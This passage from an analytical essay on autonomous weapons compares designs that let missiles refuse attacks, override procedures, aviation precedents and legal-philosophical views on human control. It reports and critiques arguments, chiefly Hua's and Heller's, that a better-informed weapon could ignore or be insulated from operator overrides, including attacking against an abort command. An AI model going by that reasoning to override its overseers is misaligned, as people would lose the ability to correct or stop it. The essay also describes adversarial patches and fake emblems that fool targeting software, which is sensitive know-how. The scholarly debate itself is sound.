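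They argue that commanders will eventually have to use such systems and "respect" their refusals. For nuclear weapons, however, they recommend only a passive refusal, something like a "gut feeling" that warns the commander, because strategic decisions will remain with people. The software would therefore have the least power over the order that could kill the most civilians. One can defend this on the grounds that wrongly blocking a nuclear order might also be disastrous, but anyone who does so accepts that stopping is not always the safer mistake.

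Arkin and colleagues give the fullest account of overrides, meaning a person's reversal of the weapon's choice. In answer to whether a robot should refuse an unethical order, they give an "unequivocal yes". A second component, the responsibility advisor, then manages what people may do about the refusal. Their scheme has four cases:

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Result | What happens |
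|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | The refusal stands |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | The operator forces the attack |
| May fire | No | Can fire | The attack goes ahead |
| May fire | Yes | Cannot fire | The operator stops the attack |

Overriding the weapon to force an attack takes many more steps than overriding it to stop one. To stop the weapon, the operator acts alone from the console and need not read or explain anything first. To force an attack, the operator must review and tick off, one by one, each prohibition that the attack would violate, along with an explanation of why the software applied it and, where available, expert opinion on similar cases. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must then authorise the attack separately. The weapon needs two valid messages, in the right order, from two different people, and neither may come from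 the launching platform. The software records the override and notifies lawyers and higher authorities, both international and within the American military. From then on the machine counts as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode it accept full responsibility for what it does.

Arkin and colleagues take their reason for allowing a forced attack from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that leaders might break the rules of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and would then have to bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues think a person might make that choice, but a robot never should. Still, they generally advise against using the override and say that it might be wise to leave it out of the design, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

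The override procedure suits an operator who accepts the robot's facts and wants to break the rule anyway. It works badly when the robot has mistaken a large dog for a child. An operator who can see the dog believes that no rule applies, yet must acknowledge a violation, find a superior and alert the lawyers, and might reasonably hesitate to do so even when certain. A better design would have one procedure for correcting a misidentification and a stricter one for doing something the operator accepts is illegal, although operators who wanted to break the law would then be tempted to claim that the software had misidentified something.

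The table also creates an engineering risk, because the same signal from the operator can stop an attack or permit one, depending on the governor's setting. Arkin and colleagues combine the two inputs with an exclusive-or, a logical operation whose result is true when exactly one input is true. Suppose the governor allows an attack and the operator, who has heard about the children in the cellar, overrides it. The weapon cannot fire. The governor then detects the child at the door and changes its own setting to "do not fire". If the operator's override is still on, the result changes to "can fire", although the operator still wants to stop the attack and the governor's setting now forbids it. The two-person rule should prevent this if engineers apply it to every change towards firing. Separate controls for stopping and forcing an attack would be safer still, and Arkin seems to have had them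 in mind. In Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*, he compares the stopping override to "a big red button" and describes the forced attack as a different mechanism.

The US Army Research Office funded Arkin's work with a three-year, $300,000 grant. When the magazine asked whether the Pentagon would use the results, he replied, "you have to ask them".

### What happens to the child

Galliott and Scholz list symbols, sites and signals of surrender that would stop an attack. A child at the front door is none of these, so the missile would continue unless the operator aborted it. Their article also says in one place that the system will not act against "protected persons", which could include civilians. If it does, the software would have to tell civilians from combatants, which is much harder than recognising a red cross. An engineer could add "small child" to the list as a visual category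 without solving that larger problem.

Their condition that the object be unexpected causes a further problem. It makes sense if planners have chosen a particular building and recorded what is around it. In the example, the missile itself selected the house, so nobody had recorded what to expect there. Engineers would have to treat every protected object in the district as unexpected, and the weapon might then abort because of a clinic that the planners already knew about.

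Arkin's governor controls whether a robot fires a weapon, so it would need some adaptation for a missile already in the air. Suppose the missile carries a governor that treats every moment of continued flight as a new decision to fire. The commander's order supplies the obligation to attack. If one of the prohibitions covers any attack with a child in view, permission changes to false at the six-second mark and the missile turns away. If the prohibition covers only excessive harm to civilians, the software must weigh the harm to one child against the military value of destroying the command post, and it may let the attack continue.

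Grimal and Pollard's software would address the same question in its second stage. Even if it found the risk to the child proportionate, it might still refuse because the attackers had not taken every practicable precaution, such as waiting for the child to leave. The third stage checks the rules of engagement, which might also forbid the attack.

The operator's right to overrule the software matters little at this speed. Suppose that under Arkin's procedure the operator needs two seconds to read and acknowledge the prohibition, and the superior needs two more to confirm (both figures are invented). With the same 1.5-second video and command delays as before, a forced attack takes 1.5 + 2 + 2 + 1.5 = 7 seconds, but only six are available.

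A passive refusal is quicker to overrule, because the operator only has to repeat the order. If that takes one second, the repeated order arrives four seconds after the detection. By then, a missile that turned away at once is 160 metres off course, and even if it turns back as hard as it can, it will miss the house by about 280 metres. A missile that stays on course while it waits can obey the repeated order. But if the operator tells it to stop, it has only two seconds left to turn and will move 40 metres off course, instead of the 360 metres it would have moved by turning at once. An engineer therefore has to choose between protecting the child and preserving the operator's chance to disagree.

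A drone that can circle for ten minutes can break off its attack, send the image and wait while the operator and the superior work through the prohibitions. There is also time for this review while a missile is still on its launcher. The differences between the three proposals therefore matter most before launch and with slow weapons. A few seconds before impact, a refusal that takes effect at once is final in practice, because no one has time to overrule it even if the procedure allows them to.

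Refusal also cannot protect the children in the cellar, because the sensors cannot detect them. The operator is their only safeguard, and an operator who relies on the missile to stop itself may ask fewer questions about the house. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists "complacency and responsibility transfer" among the potential consequences of the design it proposes.

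### False crosses and painted signs

An enemy who knows that a red cross makes missiles turn away has a reason to paint one on the roof of a command post. If the weapon can refuse to attack, the enemy only has to fool its software, not the person in charge of the attack.

Galliott and Scholz reply that faking the emblem is illegal, and class it as perfidy under Article 37 of the 1977 treaty. (Strictly, that article covers trickery used to kill, injure or capture an enemy, while Article 38 covers improper use of the emblem.) They concede that many fighters ignore the law, but argue that the military can check suspicious crosses against the Red Cross's records. They add that wide-area surveillance could detect later attempts because the symbol is distinctive. Once staff know a cross is false, they can record it as expected, so the next weapon will attack.

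This defence works best against crosses painted well before the attack. A cross that appears an hour before may not be on any list, and CNA found that even genuine notices from aid organisations tend to arrive late. Staff who can make a weapon ignore a symbol by marking it as expected can also do so by mistake with a real hospital, and the log would help investigators afterwards but would not protect the patients.

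Adding children to the list would create a worse incentive, since an enemy could keep a child near every command post. Using civilians as shields is also illegal, and armies whose operators hesitate to kill children already face this tactic. But an operator can weigh one attack against another, while a fixed rule gives the enemy the same protection every time. Grimal and Pollard's broader checks could in principle weigh the child against the target, and if that worked, they would be harder to exploit than a simple list.

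Surrender signals raise the same issue. An enemy could switch on a surrender beacon and keep fighting. A weapon that recognizes surrender by detecting a beacon would also not protect soldiers who lack one, and Galliott and Scholz's 2020 chapter lists combatants being denied surrender technology as a possible consequence.

The enemy can also attack the sensor, for instance by dazzling it. Galliott and Scholz answer that anyone who does this in self-defence is not behaving like a protected humanitarian object, so the suppressor has nothing to protect. But an attack on the sensor doesn't rule out civilians at the target, since guards at the command post can shoot at the missile while the child is walking through the door.

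A subtler deception is to alter an object in ways too small for people to notice, which can make a neural network mistake it for something else. Galliott and Scholz consider two uses of this. An enemy might paint a building so that the seeker detects a red cross that no person can see, and the missile would abort needlessly. Or someone might add marks that look like weathering to a real red cross so that the software no longer recognises it. The weapon would then attack as ordered, just as it would have without a suppressor. Someone might do this to a hospital to provoke an atrocity and blame the attacker.

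Galliott and Scholz discuss evidence from traffic signs. One team put marks that resembled wear and tear on stop signs, and a classifier labelled all of them as 45 mph speed limit signs. A second team found that a detector still recognised all of them as stop signs. The results differed because a classifier labels a picture that somebody has already cropped around the object, while a detector has to find the object in a whole scene, as a weapon's seeker would. According to Galliott and Scholz, the first team had in effect done the detector's work by hand. They could not easily imagine a pattern that would fool a detector at every distance and angle and in every light, though they called for more research.

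Those experiments date from 2017 and 2018 and no longer support so much confidence. Researchers have since fooled detectors as well, for example with a printed patch that hides the person holding it. Galliott and Scholz propose publishing the images and code so that many people can test and improve them, but this would also let an enemy practise fooling the same software.

Still, tricking the weapon into refusing does limited damage. A missile that aborts over a fake cross leaves an enemy building standing, as Devitt's deceived soldier does when she holds her fire. Deception can make a refusing weapon useless against some targets, and an army may reasonably decide not to buy it for that reason. But deception makes the weapon more dangerous to civilians than one that cannot refuse only if the aborted missile lands on them or people have stopped checking because they trust the weapon.

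### Soldiers who need the attack

The argument that an army can always attack again holds only if the attack can wait. Suppose machine-gun fire from a house has trapped a friendly patrol in the street, and the patrol calls for a missile. Six seconds before impact, the missile detects a child and turns away. A replacement takes two minutes to arrive, and by then two of the soldiers are dead. The refusal, if it was a mistake, led to deaths just as a wrongful attack would have.

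Grimal and Pollard concede only that their checks may bring "a slight increase in the risk faced by the pilot", which they consider worth accepting for fewer errors. They do not estimate the increase. In a note they add that an uncrewed weapon can perhaps be allowed to hesitate, because nobody aboard is in danger. Arkin and colleagues argue similarly that a robot needs no right of self-defence and should put civilian lives above its own survival. This is an advantage over a frightened soldier at a checkpoint, but it does not help the patrol that depends on the missile. Arkin and colleagues would, however, let a robot defend soldiers under attack, within the same prohibitions.

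Their emergency override would be little use to the patrol either, because it is slow and Walzer had in mind a danger to a whole people, not to a trapped patrol.

The proposals differ more sharply here than anywhere else. Protecting the patrol is a military advantage, and the rule of proportionality allows an attacker to weigh it against the risk to the child. Software that follows Grimal and Pollard's test could do the same, if anyone can build it and if someone has entered information about the patrol. Galliott and Scholz's suppressor cannot weigh anything. It would abort over an unexpected red cross whether or not the patrol was under fire. This simplicity makes it practical, but it would also cause some aborts that a competent commander would regret. Galliott and Scholz keep these to a minimum by limiting the suppressor's list to things that soldiers should hardly ever attack.

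Armies can reduce the problem without better software. They can keep a second weapon ready, or ask the patrol, which may be able to see the doorway, whether the figure is a child. They could also switch off the refusal function when soldiers call for urgent support, but this would remove the protection in street fighting, where civilians and soldiers are closest together and civilians need it most.

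Refusal can also save friendly soldiers. In Grimal and Pollard's dogfight example, the software stops the pilot from dropping debris on troops below. A transponder's reply to a friend-or-foe query would suit a short, fixed list of reasons to refuse, because the reply is coded and an enemy cannot copy it with paint, as it could a visible marking. An army that objects to refusals because they could endanger its soldiers should also count the cases in which they protect them.

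### Aircraft that overrule their pilots

Machines that overrule people in an emergency already exist. The best military precedent is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force has used on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It takes control when a pilot is about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an account in the Air Force's magazine, describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than eight times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to under 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when the system rolled it upright and put it into a climb.

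The Auto GCAS software predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it first prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and hands the aircraft back. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says in *Auto GCAS* that the pilot can override the system and that it has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The company's Israeli head repeated those figures when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy is about to start installing it on two of its jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

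The system took decades to gain acceptance. It worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. Colonel Pete Mapes, a doctor and pilot, reopened the question in 2003 and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. In later tests the system made 1,670 automatic climbs over 103 flights without a failure. Pilots had resisted the system, but Mark Skoog of NASA, in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, describes "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction.

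In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on an algorithm that avoided nuisance climbs, on manoeuvres like those a pilot would choose, and on training that demonstrated the system's reliability. Shapiro gives the design priorities in order as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, so avoiding interference ranks above preventing a crash. If engineers applied the same order to a weapon, they would accept that it sometimes fails to detect a child in return for fewer needless aborts. That is harder to justify, because a pilot who wants fewer interruptions bears the risk personally, whereas with a weapon the risk would fall on the child.

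Auto GCAS is closest to Galliott and Scholz's suppressor because it has one narrow trigger and does not judge the mission. Its success supports their preference for a small task done well, but its task is easier than theirs. Terrain stays where the map shows it, nobody disguises it, and the pilot almost always wants to avoid hitting it. Letting the pilot override the system alone and immediately makes sense because a pilot who does so wrongly is likely to be the one who dies. An operator who wrongly forces an attack kills somebody else, which is a good reason for Arkin's second key.

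Grimal and Pollard instead compare refusal to the anti-stall systems on airliners. An aircraft stalls when its nose points too high relative to the oncoming air and the wings lose lift. Anti-stall software corrects the pilot's error by pushing the nose down, and Grimal and Pollard want refusal to work as unobtrusively. They acknowledge in a footnote that such a system led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 MAX.

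The footnote deserves more attention than it gets. The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. According to a directive from the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), one falsely high reading could make it do so repeatedly. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots were right about the aircraft's attitude, but the software relied on one bad sensor and kept reversing their corrections. The summary of the FAA (2020) review lists the single sensor and the repeated commands among the safety issues.

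Boeing's *737 Updates* describes the repair to MCAS, which now compares two sensors before it acts and activates only once. It can never push harder than the pilot can pull, and the pilot can override it at any time. Some of this also applies to a weapon. An engineer might require the infrared camera and an ordinary camera to agree before the missile aborts. This would prevent some aborts over dogs, but the missile would also fail to abort for a child whom only one camera detects. The limit on force has no obvious equivalent in a missile, which cannot partly abort an attack.

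The crashes also show that a safety system can do harm when it is wrong, since MCAS killed people through the manoeuvre that was supposed to save them. Before launch, refusing means doing nothing, so Arkin and colleagues are right that a weapon which can only decline to fire errs on the safe side. A missile that refuses in flight has to manoeuvre with a live warhead and come down or explode somewhere, so the failsafe instruction needs as much care as the list of things that trigger it. Planners can choose an empty field in advance, but a missile that detects the child six seconds from the house can reach that field only if the field is within a few hundred metres or the missile has enough fuel to climb and fly on.

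## The view that whoever is better informed should decide

A weapon that may only refuse an attack can turn away from the child, but it is not allowed to use its camera to aim at an emptier part of the house. It must also obey an operator who stops an attack by mistake. Some writers would lift one or both of these limits and let whichever of the two, weapon or operator, has better information about who will be hurt make the decision.

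Article 57 of the 1977 treaty requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, and these writers treat human control as a means to that end. They argue that, other things being equal, a party with fresher and fuller information will spare more civilians. Sometimes the machine has the better information, as in the second and a half when only the missile has the image of the child. If the operator must decide even then, some civilians will die because of a rule meant to protect them.

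The same reasoning favours the operator when the operator knows more, for example because a neighbour has telephoned about children in the cellar, but supporters write mostly about cases in which the machine is better informed. Supporters of this view are in a minority. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds "wide agreement that humans should stay in the kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The argument from better information is a reply to people who want human control because they expect it to save lives, but not to some others, who want a human there so that someone is responsible.

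### When control costs lives

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that human control may become "unnecessary or even detrimental" to obeying the law. She is writing about future weapons that keep learning from experience, and accepts that large engineering obstacles remain.

Hua's argument is partly about speed and volume. She quotes the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who wrote that people cannot meaningfully intervene when a machine has "an informational advantage over the operator". Other scholars conclude that such weapons are unlawful, but Hua concludes that requiring a person to approve each attack would achieve little and might prevent the use of a weapon that harms fewer civilians.

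She also expects people to reject good decisions because they look strange. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, found strong moves that human convention had overlooked. A weapon that learned in a similar way might choose target X, where ten civilians would die. Its supervisor might switch the attack to target Y because it resembles earlier, safer targets, without noticing that some of the facts are different. Hua calls this "reverse automation bias", and says that in such a case the duty of constant care would require the military to insulate the weapon from human control. (As printed, her example has fewer than ten civilians dying at Y, which would make the supervisor right. The argument only works if more than ten die there.)

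The comparison with Go is weaker than it looks because a Go program receives the correct result after every game, while a weapon that has destroyed a house may never receive a count of the people in the cellar. The weapon could therefore learn from strikes wrongly recorded as successes. A supervisor also cannot easily tell a brilliant choice from a malfunction, because both are surprising. Suppose that of 100 surprising choices, 90 each save two people and ten are faults that each kill 30 (invented figures). Allowing all 100 would save 180 people and kill 300.

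The legal scholar Peter Margulies calls it "an empirical question" whether human input protects or endangers civilians. He would have the weapon request human review in riskier places, such as cities, and would let people override it at any time. Hua thinks this permanent override goes too far, because the best result may sometimes depend on nobody being able to override the weapon.

Hua proposes three safeguards in place of control. The first, which she takes from another legal scholar, Alan Schuller, is a test of whether the weapon can reasonably be predicted to comply with the law. If it can, nobody needs to approve or supervise the individual attack. The second is a duty to do better than "reasonable" where feasible, by programming the weapon to pick the option most likely to comply. Soldiers legally have to do only what is feasible, and she argues that more is feasible for a computer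 than for a person under fire. Third, she wants developers to test the weapon with many operators, as well as in different terrain and weather and with civilians in different places, because the operator's reactions are another source of unpredictability.

The testing proposal would be useful under any of the views. The other two safeguards have gaps. If a weapon keeps learning after it is tested, the test results no longer fully apply to it. The military could freeze the weapon's software and test every update, but the weapon would then lose some of the adaptability that Hua values. She also moves between minimising civilian harm and maximising the chance of compliance, and these goals can conflict. One attack might have a 99 per cent chance of being lawful and five expected civilian deaths, while another has a 95 per cent chance of being lawful and one expected death. Her standard would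 favour the first attack, although her reason for adopting that standard favours the second.

### The person in the comparison

Whether the machine is the better decision-maker depends partly on which person it is compared with. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and acts on that reasoning.

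Heller's example is a soldier who comes across children playing with realistic toy guns while their mother looks on in fear. Critics use the case to argue that a person would understand the scene and a machine would not. Heller agrees that a person could, but only if the soldier reads the mother's expression as fear and not anger, recognises that the children are playing, infers that they are not fighters, and lowers the rifle in time to avoid firing in self-defence. He then makes the soldier a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend killed, makes the boys fifteen, and adds fighting all around them. He thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

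Heller makes the same complaint about operators. One common definition of meaningful human control requires full awareness of the target area, which an operator with one second to save the child lacks. Heller concludes that, on obeying the law, "humans are the problem, not the solution", and he would have people certify weapons beforehand instead of controlling them during an attack.

Heller's criticism of the ideal soldier is persuasive, but he risks idealising the machine. A comparison that assumes an exhausted soldier surrounded by noise should also assume a weapon with dust on its lens and an enemy trying to deceive it. Heller predicts that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do. He also concedes that in some situations, including the one with the toy guns, only a human soldier is likely to comply.

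*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) and *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) also objected to the article's framing. Heller answered them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). A contest between humans and machines is a poor model of the attack on the house, where each party has information that the other lacks. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* adds that a machine's reliability at a task cannot be directly compared with a person's, because it depends on who is using the machine and where. A weapon whose camera outperforms people in a laboratory may not be better informed than its operator in a particular street.

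### Which corner to strike

Devitt extends the case for letting the machine decide beyond the example of the child and the aborted strike. She imagines a weapon on its way to a building that people have chosen. It compares the harm to bystanders from hitting one corner with the harm from hitting another, and picks the less harmful corner faster than a person could think. If the reasoning is robust, she writes, "the ends seem to justify it". She says the machine has a "timely knowledge advantage". She asks whether the weapon would still be under meaningful human control, but does not settle the question.

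This case is harder than an abort because the weapon still kills, and its software now determines who is most exposed. Suppose the camera detects four people near the north corner and one near the south, so the weapon aims south. The operator has heard that six children are sheltering in the cellar under the south corner. Aiming south looked likely to save three people, but it endangers seven instead of four. The weapon had better information about the street and the operator about the cellar, but neither had enough to choose a corner.

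Devitt offers several tests of when a machine's "belief", the data on which it acts, is justified. All of them come from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Applied to the missile, they ask different things about the report of a child:

- **Reliability:** does the process that produced the report usually produce true ones? This can be tested even if nobody can explain how the software reached its answer.
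- **Tracking:** would the software have reported a child if one were there, and reported none if the doorway were empty? Failing the first part is a miss, and failing the second is a false alarm.
- **Aptness:** is the report true because of the software's competence? An archer whose poor shot is blown onto the target has hit it by luck. Software that reports a child because there is a school sign in the picture may also be right by luck.
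- **Degree of belief:** does the software hold its conclusion with a confidence between 0 and 1 that fits the evidence, and revise it as new images arrive?

Devitt would let a drone navigate on beliefs that are merely probable, but before using lethal force it would have to meet the stricter standard of knowledge, with "appropriate human input and control". She also describes an aircraft that normally confirms a target through its own recognition software, its operator and separate intelligence. If it loses communications and has only its software, it may have to withdraw. She expects regulators to demand far more competence from a weapon than from a person, because one fault could recur in thousands of copies.

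These tests can show that one party's belief is well founded, but not that it is better founded than the other party's. To give the decision to the better-informed party, someone would have to know what both parties know, and anyone who knew that would use all of it to decide. In practice, the military would need to set a rough rule in advance. For instance, the weapon might decide when the risk is to people its camera detects in the last few seconds, and the operator might decide when the risk depends on ceasefires, timetables or cellars. That rule would work for the child at the door, but not for the choice of corners, which depends on both kinds of information.

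### Attacking against the operator's wish

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital in Kunduz by itself, though a human might have overridden it. Under a strict version of the better-informed view, that override would not work if the drone had the better information. By the same principle, if the operator mistook a dog for a child and sent an abort command, the missile could ignore the command and hit the house, or switch to a different house. No refusal design lets a weapon ignore an abort command or switch targets.

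| Writer | What the weapon may do by itself | May it attack against the operator's wish? |
|---|---|---|
| Galliott and Scholz; Grimal and Pollard; Arkin and colleagues | Refuse an attack | No |
| Margulies | Attack, asking for review in riskier places | No, people can always override it |
| Devitt | Abort, or perhaps choose a corner of an authorised building | She doesn't say, but wants human input before lethal force |
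| Schuller | Attack without further approval if compliance is reasonably predictable | Yes, on Hua's reading of him |
| Heller | Attack the kinds of target that people programmed | In effect yes, because he rejects control during the attack |
| Hua | Choose targets and attack them | Yes, if an override would lead to more civilian deaths |

A weapon that is better informed than its operator should not necessarily continue an attack. Suppose a missile's software gives a 95 per cent probability that a figure is a dog, and tests have shown that such estimates are sound. The operator thinks the figure is a child and wants the missile to turn away. The operator is probably wrong, but continuing has a 5 per cent chance of killing a child, or 0.05 expected deaths. If turning away has a 1 per cent chance of killing one person elsewhere, or 0.01 expected deaths, the missile should turn away. Now suppose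 that a friendly patrol is trapped, and that breaking off the attack has a 50 per cent chance of killing two soldiers. That is one expected death, so continuing looks better. (All the numbers are invented.) The case for letting a weapon attack against the operator's wish is therefore strongest when delay is likely to kill people. It also depends on counting a soldier's life and a child's as equal, which is a judgement that sensor data cannot settle.

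### Better data and better judgement

Critics reply that being better informed is not the same as having better judgement. A sharper camera might show a child near a command post that is directing rockets at a town, but the image would not show whether stopping the rockets justifies the risk to the child.

Heller accepts that some of these comparisons cannot be reduced to numbers, such as weighing vital civilian infrastructure against one enemy tank and its four soldiers. But he sees no reason to think that people make such comparisons well, and points out that some are easy, as when the target is extremely valuable and few civilians are near. He may be right about people, but that does not show that software makes these comparisons well. Engineers also have no agreed set of correct answers to test the software against.

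This reply holds fully if the software is better than the operator only at detecting and classifying people. But if the software also weighs lives against military advantage as well as a good commander would, there is no difference in judgement to object to.

### Choosing not to attack

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law at least as well as people do. They still object to these weapons, because the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to.

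They draw on stories collected by Walzer. In one, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have fired but didn't, partly because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Hua's weapon is programmed to minimise civilian harm, which would not lead it to spare a soldier.

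*Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force* (2025), a short piece for an Oxford blog, describes the law as a ceiling on the harm that armies may do. Armies actually do less harm than the law allows, because people hold back out of compassion, for political reasons or on a whim. Weapons programmed to attack every lawful target they find would raise the harm to that ceiling.

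This could cost civilian lives even if the weapons were more accurate. Suppose there are 100 lawful targets in a district and people attack 60 of them, killing 0.2 civilians per attack on average, or 12 in all. Machines that kill a quarter fewer civilians per attack, 0.15, but attack all 100 targets would kill 15. They would have to kill at least 40 per cent fewer per attack just to match the human total, and the enemy soldiers at the other 40 targets would be dead as well. (These figures are also invented.)

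Heller doubts that soldiers' restraint is so common or always so admirable. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the people below well enough to be moved to spare them. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers could have shot a German who was enjoying the spring weather, but they frightened him off instead. Their sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller adds that a spared soldier may go on to kill someone.

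A commander can also programme restraint, for instance by leaving barracks off the target list. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that weapons capable of restraint would weaken their objection, though they see few signs that states plan to build any. They also allow that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh it. Their objection therefore still applies even if the weapons comply perfectly, but as a reason to demand large benefits from them rather than to rule them out entirely.

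It also applies unevenly to the attack on the house. Their definition of meaningful human control includes an operator on the loop who can intervene, and a weapon's refusal to attack only adds restraint. They do have reason to oppose a missile that nobody can call off, or one that continues its attack when the operator tries to call it off.

### Dignity

One of Amoroso and Tamburrini's reasons for keeping a person in control is human dignity, an argument that has several versions. Heyns (2017), who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, wrote of "death by algorithm" as something new. In the most common version, a machine cannot grasp what it means to end a life, so a person it selects and kills dies as an object that matched a profile. A second version holds that a decision to kill is just only if it comes from human reason. In a third, from Shany and Shereshevsky, dignity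 includes the sense that one's fate is still open. A soldier in a trench can hope for mercy while a person can still choose, but once software has taken over, neither side can expect the outcome to change.

Heller replies that the weapon decides nothing, because it carries out targeting rules that people wrote. He also argues that if dying as an unseen object is undignified, as the objection holds, then many ordinary deaths in war are undignified too. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within range, and artillery crews fire at areas where they cannot see anyone. The victim of a long-range attack could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen the target, and might prefer whichever was more accurate.

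These replies mainly weaken the claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely degrading. Someone who also objects to signature strikes, in which drone crews attack unidentified men because of how they behave, can accept Heller's comparison and condemn both. Heller himself says there is no way to rebut people who hold that dignity matters more than the number of deaths, since one either shares their premise or doesn't. The dignity argument therefore applies even to a perfectly accurate machine. But many who find it persuasive would set it aside if doing so saved enough lives. Heller cites the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds but accept that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might override the objection.

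The argument is mainly about people whom a weapon selects as targets, but the child in the doorway is a bystander. It gives no reason to forbid a weapon from refusing to strike. It does weigh heavily against a missile that flies on after the operator has tried to stop it, because software has then overridden a person's decision to spare the child.

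## The view that the decision should be made before launch

Some writers want people to settle before launch whether the missile or its operator should prevail, by deciding what the weapon must do if its sensors detect something unexpected. They think six seconds before impact is a poor time to make that decision. If a child appears at the door then, the missile follows an instruction that a commander chose hours earlier, with time to think and a lawyer's advice.

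The instruction could follow any of the views described so far. A commander could decide in advance that the missile will always turn away from a child, wait for the operator, or carry on. This view differs from the others in its claim about timing, which is that people have to start before the attack because careful judgement takes longer than its last seconds.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" to govern what autonomous systems do while nobody can reach them or intervene. It is modeled on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide. Others act on the choice later, but the patient remains the author of the decision, even if it leads to death.

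The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced officers. They run the mission in simulation, slowing down fast attacks to examine each step and speeding up long, dull patrols to stay attentive. They use these runs to work out which conditions should trigger which actions. The document the commander signs describes the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it may operate in, the missions it may carry out, the laws that apply, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It also separates the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised.

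During the mission, the weapon's software compares the sensor data with the baseline in the directive. When it finds a difference, called a "delta", it looks for a matching scenario and carries out the action that people chose for that scenario. Suppose that, according to the baseline, all families have left the district. The child at the door is then a delta, and the missile takes the action that the directive prescribes for an unexpected civilian.

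Devitt thinks deciding before launch keeps responsibility with a person, because moral responsibility requires a free choice, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act on one's intentions. An operator with one second to decide may lack the last two, while a commander who has spent days in simulation can have all three. The commander may still lack knowledge of the circumstances if staff supplied only the facts that would get them to sign. Devitt also warns against turning ethical decisions into box-ticking. She suggests that the officer who signs should know the weapon intimately, and that more senior commanders should understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the weapon's use.

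The medical comparison is weakest on consent, because the patient signs for a risk to their own body, while the commander signs for a risk to the child. Devitt acknowledges that the commander may be in no physical danger, but argues that they still risk legal blame and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. Those risks give the commander a reason to be careful, but the child still has no say in the decision.

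### Extending a person's will

Wood (2026) argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon even if nobody can reach it after launch. He distinguishes between "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has already decided, and "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand their decisions to a machine.

A thermostat carries out its owner's will. Wood imagines setting one in the morning, with no way to change it later, after forgetting that a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to visit. The room is too cold for the colleague, but the thermostat was under control the whole time, and the person who forgot is at fault.

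His main example of offloading is software that recommends targets. A person approves every strike, but if they simply defer to the software, they control nothing that matters. The order of events matters because the software's recommendation comes first and influences whatever the person thinks afterwards, whereas someone who launches an autonomous weapon must first think about the targets, the bystanders and the limits to set.

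On this view, a weapon that nobody can contact after launch may be under better control than one whose operator approves each attack. But a commander can also leave a decision to software before launch, by signing a directive that planning software drafted. This is a real risk, since Devitt expects AI to help with planning.

In Wood's account, the commander controls the weapon by choosing where and when it operates, which sensors it uses, how certain a match must be before it strikes, and which objects it must never strike. He describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. He says its user should keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night when the farmers have gone home. The user must also know the weapon well enough to predict roughly what it will do, so Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

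This is a good answer to the claim that control ends at launch, but it is less useful for deciding what the missile should do about the child. If the commander never thought about children and the missile hits the house, Wood would say that the commander controlled the weapon and used it negligently, a judgment that is more useful for investigating the strike than for protecting the child.

### Moving decisions earlier

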